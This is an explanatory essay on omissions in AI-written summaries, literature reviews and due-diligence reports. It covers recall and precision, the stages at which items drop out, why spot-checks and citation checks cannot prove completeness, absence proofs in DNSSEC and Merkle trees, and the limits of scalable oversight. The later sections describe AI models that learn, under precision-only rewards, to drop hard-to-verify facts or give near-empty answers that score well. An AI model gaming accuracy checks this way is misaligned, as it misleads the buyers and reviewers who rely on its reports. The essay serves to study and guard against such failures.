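# Checking AI-written summaries, literature reviews and due-diligence reports for omissions

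## What an omission is and where a synthesis can lose something

A synthesis is a text that condenses a larger body of material, such as a summary, a literature review or the due-diligence report that advisers write for someone about to buy a company. The source material is everything the synthesis should have drawn on, whether or not its author looked at it. The author may now be an AI research assistant, a system built on a language model that searches, reads and writes a report with citations. Vendors often sell these systems as "deep research".

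An omission is an item that matters for the purpose of a synthesis and exists in the source material but is absent from the text. A commission error is a statement in the text that is false, altered or unsupported, such as an invented court case or a misquoted contract. Williams (2026) distinguishes the two in legal drafting in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of New York's court rules on AI. A lawyer can look up a suspicious citation in a database, but nothing in a draft shows that it has missed a controlling precedent, and Williams concludes that the only way to find the gap is to redo the work. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) describes the same difficulty in summaries, where an omitted fact leaves no text to verify.

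Researchers have paid far less attention to omissions than to commission errors. For *Dont ignore omissions!*, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter searched the papers of ACL 2025, a large language-technology conference, and got 96 hits for "hallucination" (the usual word for commission errors by language models) and none for "omission". A keyword count is a crude measure of attention. The neglect matters in practice because omissions can be harmful. Reiter cites a study of model recommendations on 100 real medical cases. In 23% of cases the models gave responses that could cause serious harm, and 76% of those were omissions.

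Precision and recall distinguish wrong or irrelevant inclusions from omissions. Precision is the share of reported items that are correct or relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant items that the report includes. If M is the set of items that matter and R is the set of items reported, then precision is |R ∩ M| / |R| and recall is |R ∩ M| / |M|. A report is complete when it includes every item in M, which is full recall. A reader can count R from the report alone but needs outside information to count M.

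The usual checks start from R. In a spot-check, someone verifies a sample of the statements in a report and infers the quality of the rest. In a citation check, someone opens the cited sources to see whether they support the report's statements. Software can do part of a citation check. *From Data Room to Report* (Hübers, Uedelhoven and colleagues, 2026) describes LEXI, a due-diligence system developed with a German law firm. LEXI looks for each quoted passage in the source document and highlights the page only if it finds a match.

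### What matters depends on the reader

A summary has to leave most things out, so missing content counts as an omission only if the summary needed it. According to Reiter, a text must include the content needed for its communicative goal, and adding unimportant material may make it less useful.

Accountants have a formal version of this. The IFRS Foundation, which is responsible for international accounting standards, treats information as material if leaving it out "could reasonably be expected to influence decisions" that the main users of a financial report make. Deal lawyers agree with the client on what counts as material. The covering letter in Bloomberg Law's *M&A Due Diligence Issues Reporting Template* states that the report highlights legal issues instead of summarising everything the firm reviewed, and it lists the areas that other advisers will handle. In *Legal Due Diligence*,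 Poxon, Prowse and colleagues (2026) say that they increasingly write such "red flag" reports. They recommend that buyers weigh each issue by its commercial consequences. For example, a failure to assign the rights in the company's core software is far more serious than a procedural slip in a minor jurisdiction.

Calling something an omission therefore takes two judgments. *OmitEHR* (2026), which describes a system for finding gaps in AI-written hospital summaries, defines them as salience, whether a sentence from the patient's record belongs in the summary, and coverage, whether the summary includes its content. The system estimates salience as the probability that a clinician would include the content, which it learns from summaries written by clinicians. This is a sensible proxy, but the system will repeat those clinicians' habitual omissions. Karkehabadi and colleagues test only coverage,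 so someone else has to choose which facts to check for.

### Thirty clauses in 12,000 documents

Suppose the buyer of a company has an AI assistant review 12,000 documents in the seller's virtual data room, an online archive of the company's papers. Thirty of them contain a clause that could stop the deal, typically a change-of-control clause, which requires a customer's or lender's consent when the company changes owners. The assistant's report lists 24 of the 30, all correctly. Its precision is 24/24, or 100%, but its recall is 24/30, or 80%, because it omits six clauses.

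The buyer sees a report with 24 findings, and every citation opens on the right clause. The report does not include the total number of relevant clauses, which is thirty. Outside a made-up example nobody knows that total, so nobody can calculate that the report found 80% of them. The six missing clauses are among the 11,976 documents that the report does not name, about one clause for every 2,000 documents.

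A literature review can fail in the same way. Suppose a ministry wants to know whether pupils come to school more often when they get meals there. A review written for it needs to take account of all the relevant trials. The World Bank's *The evidence AI leaves behind* reports a test of the Bank's own search tool on 29 systematic reviews, which try to find every study on their question. The test measured what share of the trials in those reviews the tool could find, counting only trials in its database. Searching by catalogue label found 45% on average, searching by meaning found 85%, and the two together found 88%. A review written from the 45% could still describe each of its trials correctly. The reviewers' lists stand in for M here, so a trial that the reviewers also missed does not count as missing.

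### Five places where an item can drop out

An item can disappear at five points on its way into a synthesis, and a checker has to look somewhere different for each. Anything lost early stays missing through the later stages. *PARIS* (2026), which describes a system for automating literature reviews, starts from the problem that the synthesis stage cannot recover a record the search missed.

The earliest loss happens before the assistant starts, when nobody discloses or publishes the item. In due diligence, the seller may never have put a contract in the data room. The review in Bloomberg Law's template covers only what the company and its advisers had made available there by a stated date, plus any outside material that the letter lists. Rereading all 12,000 documents would not reveal the missing contract, so a checker has to consult public registers, search for liens and court judgments,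 or question the company directly. In a literature review, the missing item may be a study that its researchers never published. The recall figure calculated above doesn't include these losses. If the seller had left two more contracts with a deal-breaking clause out of the data room, the buyer's true recall would be 24 out of 32, or 75%, even though the report would be the same.

Next, the search may fail to return a document that is there. Say this accounts for two of the six missing clauses, because the contracts speak of a "transfer of shares" and the assistant searched for "change of control". A checker would read the queries, then run others with different wording or a different index to see what else comes up. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) uses the phrase "bias of ignorance" for essential papers that never enter consideration without the researcher knowing. Reading the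 retrieved documents better does not fix this. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *ScholarCatalyst*, asked researchers which earlier papers had advanced their projects, or could have, and then had AI agents look for those papers from the original research question. Letting an agent read past the abstracts changed the share it found by at most four percentage points. Giving another agent the finished paper's bibliography raised the share it found for the projects' central questions from 39% to 74%.

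A search can also return a document that nobody then reads. For example, one of the six clauses may be in a scanned side letter that the software cannot decipher. To catch this, the checker needs a processing log that shows which files opened, which failed, and how much of each one the assistant read. Some systems record such failures clearly. LEXI labels unreadable or locked files NO_ACCESS. *ReviewPilot* (2026) includes screens from a system that helps with systematic reviews. They show a biomedical review in which 1,705 records were selected and the full text of 1,369 was obtained, and they mark the stage as partial because 336 papers had no PDF. If a finished review cited only the papers that had been read, its readers could not tell that the other 336 were missing. Partial reading is harder to spot. Some search agents save effort by fetching only one section of a page, so a clause in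 the next section goes unread although the log shows the document as opened.

The assistant can also read an item and leave it out because it judges it unimportant. Two more of the six are lost this way, in supplier contracts that looked routine. To find these omissions, the checker has to examine the discarded items and the rule used to discard them. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes 209 records, 18.5% of the total, that four screening workflows had all excluded. A later run with another model kept 13 of them. On a second look, 11 were clearly irrelevant and two should have gone forward for full reading, though nobody had checked whether those two were eligible.

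Sometimes a fixed list of questions determines what counts as important before anyone opens a file. LEXI chooses the list for each document by its type, so a document filed under the wrong type gets the wrong questions. In tests on two small data rooms, the strongest model ranked the correct type first for 98.1% and 95.2% of documents. If those rates held for 12,000 documents, between about 230 and 580 would initially be misfiled. Lawyers can correct the filing, but LEXI is designed to direct their attention to documents where the model had low confidence.

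Last, the assistant may have the item in its notes but leave it out of the report, as when the sixth clause is lost during drafting. The cause may be lack of space, careless drafting or intent. This loss is the easiest to check if the notes survive, because someone can compare them with the report line by line. LEXI makes this comparison possible by drafting its report from a stored record of findings that lawyers have reviewed. Hübers and colleagues have not yet formally evaluated the drafting stage, however, and still plan to measure completeness. Omissions are harder to notice when reading the report alone. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research assistants on everyday tasks with around 20 requirements each, reports left out names, figures and dates that the task had asked for, but the narrative still seemed coherent.

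In a due-diligence report, LEXI leaves a topic blank when the reviewed record contains nothing relevant to it. The blank may mean that the company has no clause on that topic, that the seller withheld the contract, or that the file was unreadable or misfiled.

The most common type of loss seems to depend on the collection and the assistant. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Inspect, Fetch*, sorted the failures of search agents. On a collection of about 100,000 web pages, the agents never surfaced a page with the needed evidence for 43–47% of the questions. On two collections drawn from Wikipedia, they typically failed by opening such a page and still answering wrongly, which happened on 48–60% of questions. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SearchAuditor*, examined 1,243 failed runs by eight models and attributed only 22.8% of them to evidence that the agent never retrieved.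 In a quarter of the failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in text the agent had already retrieved. Agents that searched more had fewer failures from missing evidence and more from mishandling what they had found. Both studies used questions with known answers, so wrong answers could be detected, but the buyer with 24 correct findings has no known answer that would reveal an omission.

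### Judging work that nobody can redo

Supervision of AI often relies on the generator–verifier gap, which is how much easier it is to judge a piece of work than to produce it. Where the gap is wide, a weak checker can supervise a strong worker. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that reliable checkers that are hard to game and take few resources to run exist today only where formal rules decide what is correct, as in mathematical proofs, running programs and games. Elsewhere, checking can take essentially the same competence as doing the work, according to *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics. Scalable oversight is the field that looks for ways round this. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) describes the field's aim as reliable supervision even when the task exceeds a human judge's capabilities. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*,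 Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) give an example close to due diligence, in which a model reads hundreds of pages of a company's records and marks which laws the company has broken. Having an expert reread everything to check the answer would cost too much.

Completeness is hard to check. Confirming one of the 24 clauses takes minutes, but finding a twenty-fifth means doing the assistant's job again. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in language models. When asked whether a given word met a stated rule, models of increasing size scored from 0.60 to 0.77 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. When asked to list every word that met the rule, they scored from 0.26 to 0.48. The models answered without reasoning first, and when GPT-5.1 could reason, its gap almost disappeared. But this remedy needs a compact rule to apply, and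 "could sink the deal" is not one. Guan and colleagues propose a method that checks a long computation with few human judgments, provided that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the underlying judgments changed. The verdict that a report has missed nothing does not meet that condition, since a different judgment on one document in 12,000 can overturn it.

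## Why one query exposes an error but cannot rule out an omission

Suppose the report on the data room listed a 25th contract that contained no change-of-control clause. A reader who opened that contract would see the mistake. The contract is a witness, a single item that proves or refutes a claim once found. Anyone who checks every contract on the list will find it, because the report names it.

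Any one of the six missing contracts would also be enough to prove that the report has missed something, but the report doesn't show where to find them among the other 11,976 documents. No single document can prove that nothing is missing, because that claim covers all of them.

"Every finding is correct" is also a claim about every member of a set, but the report lists all 24 findings, and a reader can check them in an afternoon. The omission asymmetry is that checking one statement can expose a commission error, while ruling out omissions requires examining material outside the text.

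### Two data rooms that look the same

Chen and colleagues, who also test language models, give a short proof of this asymmetry (their Observation 2). They write S* for the set of items that truly belong and Ŝ for the reported set (M and R in the previous section). V is the set of everything that might belong, here the 12,000 documents.

The proof assumes that the reviewer has a perfect membership test, which shows whether any document the reviewer names belongs to S*. However, the reviewer can run fewer tests than there are unreported documents (11,976 here) and has no coverage certificate, which is trusted information about the whole set, such as a complete register or a known count.

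Under these conditions, the reviewer can easily find wrong inclusions with at most 24 tests, one for each reported document. Any document that doesn't belong fails its test.

For omissions, imagine a very patient reviewer who tests 11,975 of the unreported documents and gets a negative result every time. One document, x, remains untested. Two possible truths fit everything the reviewer has seen:

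- S₁* = Ŝ, so the report is complete.
- S₂* = Ŝ ∪ {x}, so the report has missed x.

The test results are the same in both cases, so a reviewer who relies on them will reach the same verdict in both and be wrong in one. Choosing the next document to test cleverly doesn't help, because every result is negative in both cases. Only a test on x would distinguish the two cases. The same argument works for any two possible truths that agree on the reported items and differ only on documents the reviewer never tests.

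The result assumes a perfect test, but it also applies to real reviewers, who make mistakes. If an infallible reviewer cannot certify that the report is complete, a fallible one cannot either.

Chen and colleagues note a limit to the result: nobody can certify the absence of omissions under these conditions, but people can still notice them. A lawyer may remember that the company's bank always insists on a change-of-control clause, look for the loan agreement, and find that the report left it out. The lawyer has named x from outside knowledge. Such suggestions can also introduce errors, and the models in the paper's experiments often proposed additions that did not belong.

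The proof implies that a review which only deletes entries cannot raise recall. Suppose a draft lists the 24 correct contracts and six wrong ones, giving it 80% precision and 80% recall. Deleting the six errors raises precision to 100%, but recall stays at 80% however many times the review is repeated. The final report is shorter and every entry in it is right, which may make it look more thorough than the draft.

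The result does not depend on how hard any problem is to compute. The proof only counts tests, so it holds whether or not P equals NP, that is, whether or not every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. A faster reader finishes each test sooner but needs just as many tests.

### How many documents a reviewer would have to open

A buyer who cannot have certainty may settle for a good chance of catching an omission. Let N be the number of unreported documents, k the number that contain a missed clause, and n the number that a reviewer opens at random. The chance that the reviewer finds none of the missed clauses is

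C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k,

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n documents from N.

With N = 11,976, k = 6 and n = 300, this comes to about 86%, so a reviewer who opens 300 documents has only a 14% chance of finding any of the six missed clauses. At five minutes a document, reading them takes 25 hours. For a 95% chance, the reviewer would have to read about 4,700 documents, which would take roughly ten working weeks.

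Errors in the report are far easier to find than omissions. If six of the 24 findings were wrong, a reader who checked nine at random would have a 96% chance of finding at least one error.

Opening those 4,700 documents would also give the reviewer only a good chance of finding at least one of the six missed clauses. For a 95% chance of finding all six, the reviewer would have to open all but about a hundred of the unreported documents. Omissions are even harder to find when a report is nearly complete. If the report had missed only one clause, a sample of 300 documents would have a 2.5% chance of including it, and the reviewer would have to open about 11,400 for a 95% chance. To be certain that no clause was missed, the reviewer would have to open all 11,976.

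A sample that contains no omissions can still leave many undetected. Suppose the reviewer opens 300 of the unreported documents and finds no missed clauses. If the report had missed 117 clauses, a sample of that size would still contain none of them about one time in twenty, so the reviewer can conclude with 95% confidence only that the report missed no more than about 117. That is around 1% of the unreported documents, but if the report missed that many, its 24 findings would be out of a possible 141, a recall of 17%.

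A reviewer can read fewer documents by sampling the most likely folder instead of the whole data room. If all six missed clauses were in a folder of 1,500 commercial contracts, opening about 590 of those at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. This depends on the contracts having been filed correctly. The scanned side letter might well be under correspondence, and then even reading the entire contracts folder would not find it.

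### When someone has already done the counting

Observation 2 excludes coverage certificates because they give the reader information about the whole set. With the right information of this kind, a reader can sometimes check for omissions quickly, but somebody has to produce it first.

Omissions are simplest to check for when the sources form a short, closed list. If the company's finance director has signed a list of its nine loan agreements, a reader can open all nine and see whether the report missed a clause in any of them. But the reader needs a reason to trust the list, because if the director forgot a tenth agreement when compiling it, the check won't reveal it.

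A trusted count gives the reader less. A buyer who knew that the room held exactly thirty relevant clauses could confirm the 24 findings and conclude that six were missing. The buyer has to confirm them because a report with 24 right entries and six wrong ones would also match the count. Chen and colleagues note that a certificate like this reveals a gap without filling it. A buyer who then read the unreported documents in random order would open about 10,270, on average, before finding the last of the six. The count would let the buyer stop there, but someone would normally have to find the clauses first to produce it.

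A short rule can replace the list if software can run it over the material. "Signed after 1 January 2024" is such a rule, if someone has recorded the dates. When Chen and colleagues asked their models for code to pick out the matching words, instead of a list, the code was almost perfect. But the researchers had stated the rule in the prompt, and they warn that real checking rarely starts with a stated rule.

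In a due-diligence review of 12,000 documents, a search for the phrase "change of control" covers every document at once, so nobody has to test them one by one. But it finds only that phrase, so it misses contracts that say "transfer of shares" instead, as well as any unreadable scan. Before using the search as proof that no such clause exists, a reviewer must establish that every relevant clause would use the phrase and that every file is readable.

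### Signed proofs that something is absent

When a program looks up a name such as b.example.org in the internet's domain name system (DNS), the correct answer may be that the name does not exist. An attacker who could forge that answer could make a real website unreachable, so DNSSEC, a set of security extensions to DNS, includes a way to prove that a name does not exist.

*Authenticated Denial of Existence in the DNS* (Gieben and Mekking, 2014) explains why simpler methods would not work. The designers wanted operators to sign their answers in advance, but nobody can sign a separate denial for every possible nonexistent name. A single general-purpose denial would be unsafe, because an attacker could reuse it to answer a request for a real name. Signing each denial on request was too slow for the hardware available before 2000 and would have required a private signing key on every server.

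The designers solved this by sorting the names and signing the gaps between them. For example, a zone, the part of the system that one operator manages, might contain three names: example.org, a.example.org and d.example.org. The operator signs three records, each of which gives a name and the next name in order. The last record points back to the first name. A program that requests b.example.org receives the signed record that runs from "a" to "d". Because the record gives "d" as the next name after "a", it proves that there is no "b". The same record would prove that there is no "c". A full reply also needs a similar record to rule out a wildcard, an entry that matches names the zone does not list individually.

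Each record also lists the types of data that exist under its name. Gieben and Mekking write, "By specifying what you do have, you implicitly tell what you don't have." A program can therefore confirm that a.example.org exists but has no address of a particular type.

This check is quick for the program because the operator has already listed, sorted and signed every name. But anyone can follow the records from one name to the next and reconstruct the whole zone, which some operators want to keep private. The records and signatures also make large zones much bigger. A later version scrambles the names and lets operators leave some out of the chain, but a gap that may contain skipped names no longer proves that no name exists there.

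*Compact Denial of Existence in DNSSEC* (Huque, Elmerot and Gudmundsson, 2025) specifies a method in which the server signs a denial on request for the exact name queried, so the reply reveals nothing about neighbouring names. But the operator has to keep the private key on a server that attackers can reach over the internet, and the server still needs the full list of names to know which ones to deny.

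Merkle trees provide similar proofs for collections of files or other data. A hash function turns each file into a short code that is, for practical purposes, unique to it. A Merkle tree combines these codes in pairs, level by level, until a single code at the top, the root, represents the whole collection. Any change to the collection changes the root. *Efficient Sparse Merkle Trees* (Dahlberg, Pulls and Peeters, 2016) describes a version with a separate place for every code the hash function could produce, almost all of them empty. To prove that a file is absent, someone shows that its place is empty and supplies the other codes needed to recompute the root. Dahlberg and colleagues report generating a proof in under four milliseconds. The person checking the proof must already have a trustworthy copy of the root.

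If the host of a data room published a root on the day the room closed, it could later prove that a particular file had not been there. That might settle a dispute over what the seller disclosed. It would not help the buyer with the six missed clauses, because the proof concerns one exact file and the buyer wants to know about any document with a certain kind of clause. To build a signed index that covered this, someone would have to read all 12,000 documents and label each one by the clauses it contains, and any label they missed would also be missing from the index.

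DNS also has an advantage over due diligence because an operator's list determines which names exist in its zone. A name that is not on the list does not exist, but a contract can bind a company even if nobody has uploaded it to the data room.

### Is checking as much work as searching?

Checking for completeness should not take much more work than starting again, because a checker with the same information as the assistant can make a second list and compare the two. Although finding a missed clause means repeating part of the assistant's search, checking can take a good deal less work than the original task.

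In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) compares how long tasks take to do with how long they take to check. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Fact-checking an essay may take longer than writing it. Another example is BrowseComp, a set of hard questions for web-searching agents. Finding an answer can mean visiting hundreds of websites, but a checker can search directly for whether a proposed answer fits the question.

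Sudoku and BrowseComp answers are easy to check because they have features that a due-diligence report lacks. A Sudoku grid has 81 squares, so an omission is visible as an empty square. A BrowseComp question needs only one answer, so a reader who has it does not have to look for others. If the task were to list every answer that fits, the reader could still confirm each one quickly but would have to search for any that were left out.

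Wei observes that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key or a thorough set of software tests. A coverage certificate is advance work of this kind. Partial preparation can fall short. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous Dutch players would help a checker, but Wei expects that many answers would still take work to check. A player who isn't on the list may be a Dutch footballer who isn't famous.

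The same essay proposes a "verifier's law", that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily people can verify the results. If that is right, AI research assistants will be easier to train to write correct statements than to write complete reports. Software can check a quotation against its source, but to score a report's recall it needs a list of what the report should have included. Developers can train on collections that already have such a list, but this rewards completeness only on material that someone has already searched.

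Checking can be harder than producing. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Checking is harder here because the method must handle any program, whereas the programmer can choose one that stops. The intuition that checking is generally easier comes largely from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the examples that support it were selected for that property.

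Checking a list can also take longer than producing it when the author knows something that the checker doesn't. A company lawyer who negotiated all thirty contracts might list them from memory in an hour, but the buyer would still have to go through the data room to confirm that there were no others.

To make the work easier to check, a buyer could require the assistant to record a verdict on each of the 12,000 documents. Each omission would then become a false statement in the record, such as "no relevant clause" beside a contract that has one. The reader would know exactly what to check, but a random sample would be no more likely to find six false entries among 11,976 than to find six missed clauses.

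The buyer saves more when candidates are easy to judge. A checker only has to see whether a clause is there, without analysing it or writing it up. Checking all 11,976 documents would take about 100 hours at half a minute each, or about 1,000 hours at five minutes each.

A second AI model could do this first pass, and a person could then read only what it flagged. Suppose the model recognises 95% of relevant clauses and wrongly flags 1% of the other documents. It would flag about 125 documents, of which about six would be real. Chen and colleagues give the general formula for precision in this situation:

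precision = b·TPR / (b·TPR + (1 − b)·FPR).

b is the share of documents that are relevant, TPR is the share of relevant documents that the model flags, and FPR is the share of irrelevant documents that it flags. The precision in the example is only 4.5%, but a person can read the 125 flagged documents in a day or two. Because the model reads every document, the limit on the number of tests no longer applies, and the result depends on the model's accuracy. If its errors were independent, it would catch all six clauses 74% of the time. They probably aren't, because a clause that one model overlooked may have unusual wording or a bad scan that makes the second model miss it too.

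Checking also takes less work when one counterexample is enough. A buyer who only wants to know whether to send the report back can stop at the first missed clause. If the report missed six, a buyer reading in random order would open about 1,700 documents on average before finding one. If it missed 60, the average would be under 200. A buyer can therefore reject a very incomplete report fairly quickly, but would have to read much more to test a good one, and every document if the report is complete.

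Many everyday checks work because they don't have to catch everything. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one partly because the reviewer is allowed to miss some faults. A modest chance of being caught may discourage fraud, even though it does not show that any particular set of accounts is honest.

Similarly, in software security, it is hard to show that a program has no vulnerabilities but usually much easier to confirm one that somebody has pointed out. A buyer could pay a rival searcher to look for missed clauses, then check each one it reports in minutes. If the rival found none, the buyer would still need to know how thoroughly it had searched.

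## What passing a spot-check or a citation check shows

A buyer who cannot read 12,000 documents will usually check the report instead. Spot-checks and citation checks start from the report's contents, so they can miss omissions.

Suppose the data-room report makes 400 factual statements, such as who signed each contract, when, and what a clause requires. For a spot-check, a reviewer draws 60 of them at random, opens the documents behind them and finds no errors. If a share p of all the statements were wrong, the chance of such a clean sample would be about (1 − p)^60. By convention, the reviewer rules out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. For a sample of n statements, the borderline value satisfies

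(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With n = 60 it gives 5% (the exact figure is 4.9%), so the reviewer can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 20 of the 400 statements are wrong. Lowering the limit to 1% would take a sample of about 300 with no errors.

The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the reviewer recognises every error. If the reviewer checks only the first few pages, the result applies only to those pages. If they notice only 80% of the errors in the sample, the lowest limit they can set is about 6%.

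A missed clause is not among the 400 statements, so the reviewer cannot draw it. The 60 sampled statements would pass just as easily if the report had included 24 of 24 clauses, 24 of 30 or 24 of 300. Checking all 400 statements would show how many are wrong, but the buyer would learn nothing about recall.

### Opening every citation

A citation check can cover the whole report instead of a sample. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that does this for AI-written research reports. It splits the text into separate claims, links each claim to the sources that should support it, retrieves those sources and has a language model judge whether they do. Most earlier checkers looked only at sentences with an explicit citation. This one also checks sentences whose source appears earlier in the report, by identifying the previous sentences they depend on and using those citations.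 In tests the software picked up roughly 90% of the claims in a text, so even a check of the whole report can miss some of the statements in it.

A spot-check or citation check opens only documents that the report cites, so neither would open a supplier contract that the report doesn't cite. A human reader may still notice an omission by accident, for example by opening a loan agreement to confirm its date and seeing a consent clause that the report doesn't mention. Software that tests only whether the agreement supports the stated date would miss the clause.

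Researchers often score AI research assistants on "citation recall", which *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) defines as the share of claims that their cited sources support. The name can make a citation check sound more thorough than it is, because the measure is a form of precision. A report could score 100% after finding only one of fifty relevant sources.

### Does a clean check make completeness more likely?

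Bayes' rule shows how much a buyer should learn from a pass:

odds of completeness after a pass = odds before × P(pass | complete) / P(pass | incomplete).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Omitting six clauses does not make the other 24 harder to quote correctly. If 90% of complete reports and 90% of incomplete ones pass the check, the ratio is 1, and passing is no evidence of completeness. A buyer who thought before the check that there was a 40% chance the report was complete should still think so afterwards.

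An experienced lawyer might object that people who cite carefully also tend to search carefully. A trainee who quotes every clause accurately has probably also read the whole folder. The objection is reasonable, and this link can make the ratio larger than 1.

Suppose half of all reports come from careful authors, whose reports pass a spot-check 90% of the time and are complete 60% of the time. The other half come from careless authors, whose reports pass 50% of the time and are complete 20% of the time. Suppose also that within each group, passing is unrelated to completeness. Then 80% of complete reports pass, but so do 63% of incomplete ones. A pass raises the probability that a report is complete from 40% to 46%, and a failure lowers it to 27%. Checking more statements would identify careful authors more reliably, but it could never raise the probability above 60%, because only 60% of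 careful authors' reports are complete.

The objection is strongest when the reader knows little about the author, authors differ a lot, and the same habits affect both searching and citing. A buyer who has used one assistant on fifty deals knows how carefully it cites, and learns little when another report passes. Authors who expect a citation check have a reason to cite carefully even if they searched badly. In an AI system, searching and citing may be separate components, and developers can improve one without changing the other.

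*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model running on a laptop wrote 63 cited briefs. Each brief covered the subject of a published paper, whose bibliography served as the list of sources to find. When Chaganti gave the model 1,500 characters of each source instead of 400, the share of cited claims with support rose from 45% to 58%, but the share of listed papers that it cited stayed at about 40%. The search stage was the same in both versions, so the experiment shows that citations can become better supported without any improvement in the search, but not how often this happens in practice.

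Another comparison in the same experiment is stronger evidence against the objection. When Chaganti gave the model the right papers directly, it cited 63% of them, compared with 40% when it had to search. But with only 400 characters of each paper to go on, the share of supported claims was 37%, compared with 45% when it searched. A reader who chose between the two sets of briefs by checking citations would have picked the set that covered fewer of the right papers.

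Han and colleagues graded the integrity of each system's information, which includes whether citations support claims, and separately graded how well its reports fulfilled the request. Among the eight systems that searched the web, OpenAI's deep research tool scored highest on integrity, with 7.14 out of 10, but scored 4.67 for fulfilling the request. GPT-5 with web search scored highest for fulfilling the request, with 5.57, but second lowest on integrity, with 5.63. Across all eight systems, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.08, which gives no evidence that systems with better citations also have better coverage. This is a rough comparison, because fulfilling a request involves more than completeness and the sample is small.

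### Seven correct citations and a wrong conclusion

An omission can also change what the remaining statements mean. Take the ministry that wants to know whether school meals raise attendance, and suppose that ten trials of equal size have tested the question. In seven, meals raised attendance by 0.3 days a week. In the other three, attendance fell by 0.5 days. The average effect is

(7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.5) / 10 = +0.06,

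which is close to nothing. A review that leaves out the three unfavourable trials reports an average of +0.3, five times as large.

Every citation in that review is correct. Each of the seven trials did find +0.3, so their average is also +0.3. The review also looks more certain than it should, because all of its trials agree, whereas three in ten trials in the full set found an effect in the opposite direction. The error is in generalizing from the seven trials' results to the effect of meals on attendance, and no single source contradicts that generalization.

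Recall alone does not measure how much omissions distort a review's average. The review included seven of the ten trials, a recall of 70%. If it had missed two favourable trials and one unfavourable one, its recall would have been the same, but its average would have been +0.07, close to the correct value. The distortion comes from a link between a trial's result and whether the review included it. Such links are common enough to worry about, because researchers may leave disappointing trials unpublished and writers may prefer a simple account. *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) gives an example of the same failure in a language model, which presents one side of a disputed question without mentioning that the evidence conflicts.

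The same thing can happen in the data room with just two documents. A report may correctly state that the company's loan agreement lets it change owners without the bank's consent. If a scanned side letter restores the consent requirement and the report omits the letter, the buyer will wrongly conclude that the bank's consent isn't needed.

### When accuracy is the only grade

If readers judge reports by the share of statements that pass a check, writers have a reason to leave things out. Suppose S of a draft's T statements would pass. Adding another with probability q of passing changes the expected share from S/T to (S + q)/(T + 1), which is an increase only if q is greater than S/T. If 19 of the 20 statements in a draft would pass, or 95%, the writer gets a higher expected share by leaving out any further statement with less than a 95% chance of passing.

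For example, if the scan of the side letter is poor and the assistant thinks there is an 80% chance that a checker would accept its reading, including the letter lowers the expected score to 94.3%. The buyer would much rather know about a possible consent requirement than have a report that scores 0.7 points higher. Facts that are hard to support tend to come from bad scans, ambiguous drafting and conflicting sources, which is also where a buyer most needs help.

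Language models respond to this incentive in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for factual precision learned to write much shorter and less detailed answers. They point out that one correct fact gives the same perfect precision as fifty and is far easier to produce. They instead used a reward with three parts: precision, a bonus that grows with the number of supported facts, and a comparison with a reference answer for quality and relevance. The comparison was needed because a model can also add correct facts that don't answer the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, a model said he was an immigration attorney and then gave a long list of correct facts about immigration law.

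Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that training with the full reward lowered the hallucination rate by 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of supported facts per answer by 23%. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce this with a tenth of the training steps. Precision rose slightly, but the number of supported facts fell. Their result does not refute the original because their training was shorter.

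Amatya and colleagues also show that a nearly empty answer can score well on precision. They applied five methods for improving factual accuracy to the same model and asked each version for biographies. The version trained with a method called FAITH had the highest precision, 37.4%, against 35.1% for the untrained model. But it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography, against 12 for the untrained model, and scored 1.9% on a measure of recall, against 47.2%. FAITH trains on very short answers, so its brevity may have little to do with the incentive, but a reader who saw only the precision scores would still have ranked it first.

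Automatic checkers add to the problem by rejecting true statements. VeriScore, the checker in this study, gives the same label to false claims and to true claims for which it finds no evidence. Amatya and colleagues had two people check 300 of its decisions. When both agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A writer who deleted everything VeriScore rejected would lose a lot of sound material.

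The incentive also discourages wider searching. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether research agents find the papers that experts cite. In its tests, three newer agents raised their recall mainly by listing more papers, and their precision fell. A grader who counted only wrong entries would have marked them down for the longer lists.

### Reviews that only remove things

A review stage can push a report the same way, since a review that only deletes entries cannot raise recall. Chen and colleagues put this in an equation for repeated rounds of review. In round t the reviewer strikes a set of items Dₜ from the reported set Ŝₜ, which leaves Ŝₜ₊₁ = Ŝₜ \ Dₜ. If everything struck out is wrong, then

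πₜ₊₁ ≥ πₜ, ρₜ₊₁ = ρₜ, and S* \ Ŝₜ₊₁ = S* \ Ŝₜ,

where π is precision, ρ is recall and S* is the set of items that truly belong. The last part means that the omitted items are the same ones after every round.

In practice the result may be worse, because reviewers may also delete correct items, which the equation does not account for. Chaganti tested a filter that removed claims from briefs if the cited sources did not seem to support them. The filter raised the share of supported claims from 44% to 69% but lowered the share of relevant papers cited from 39% to 27%.

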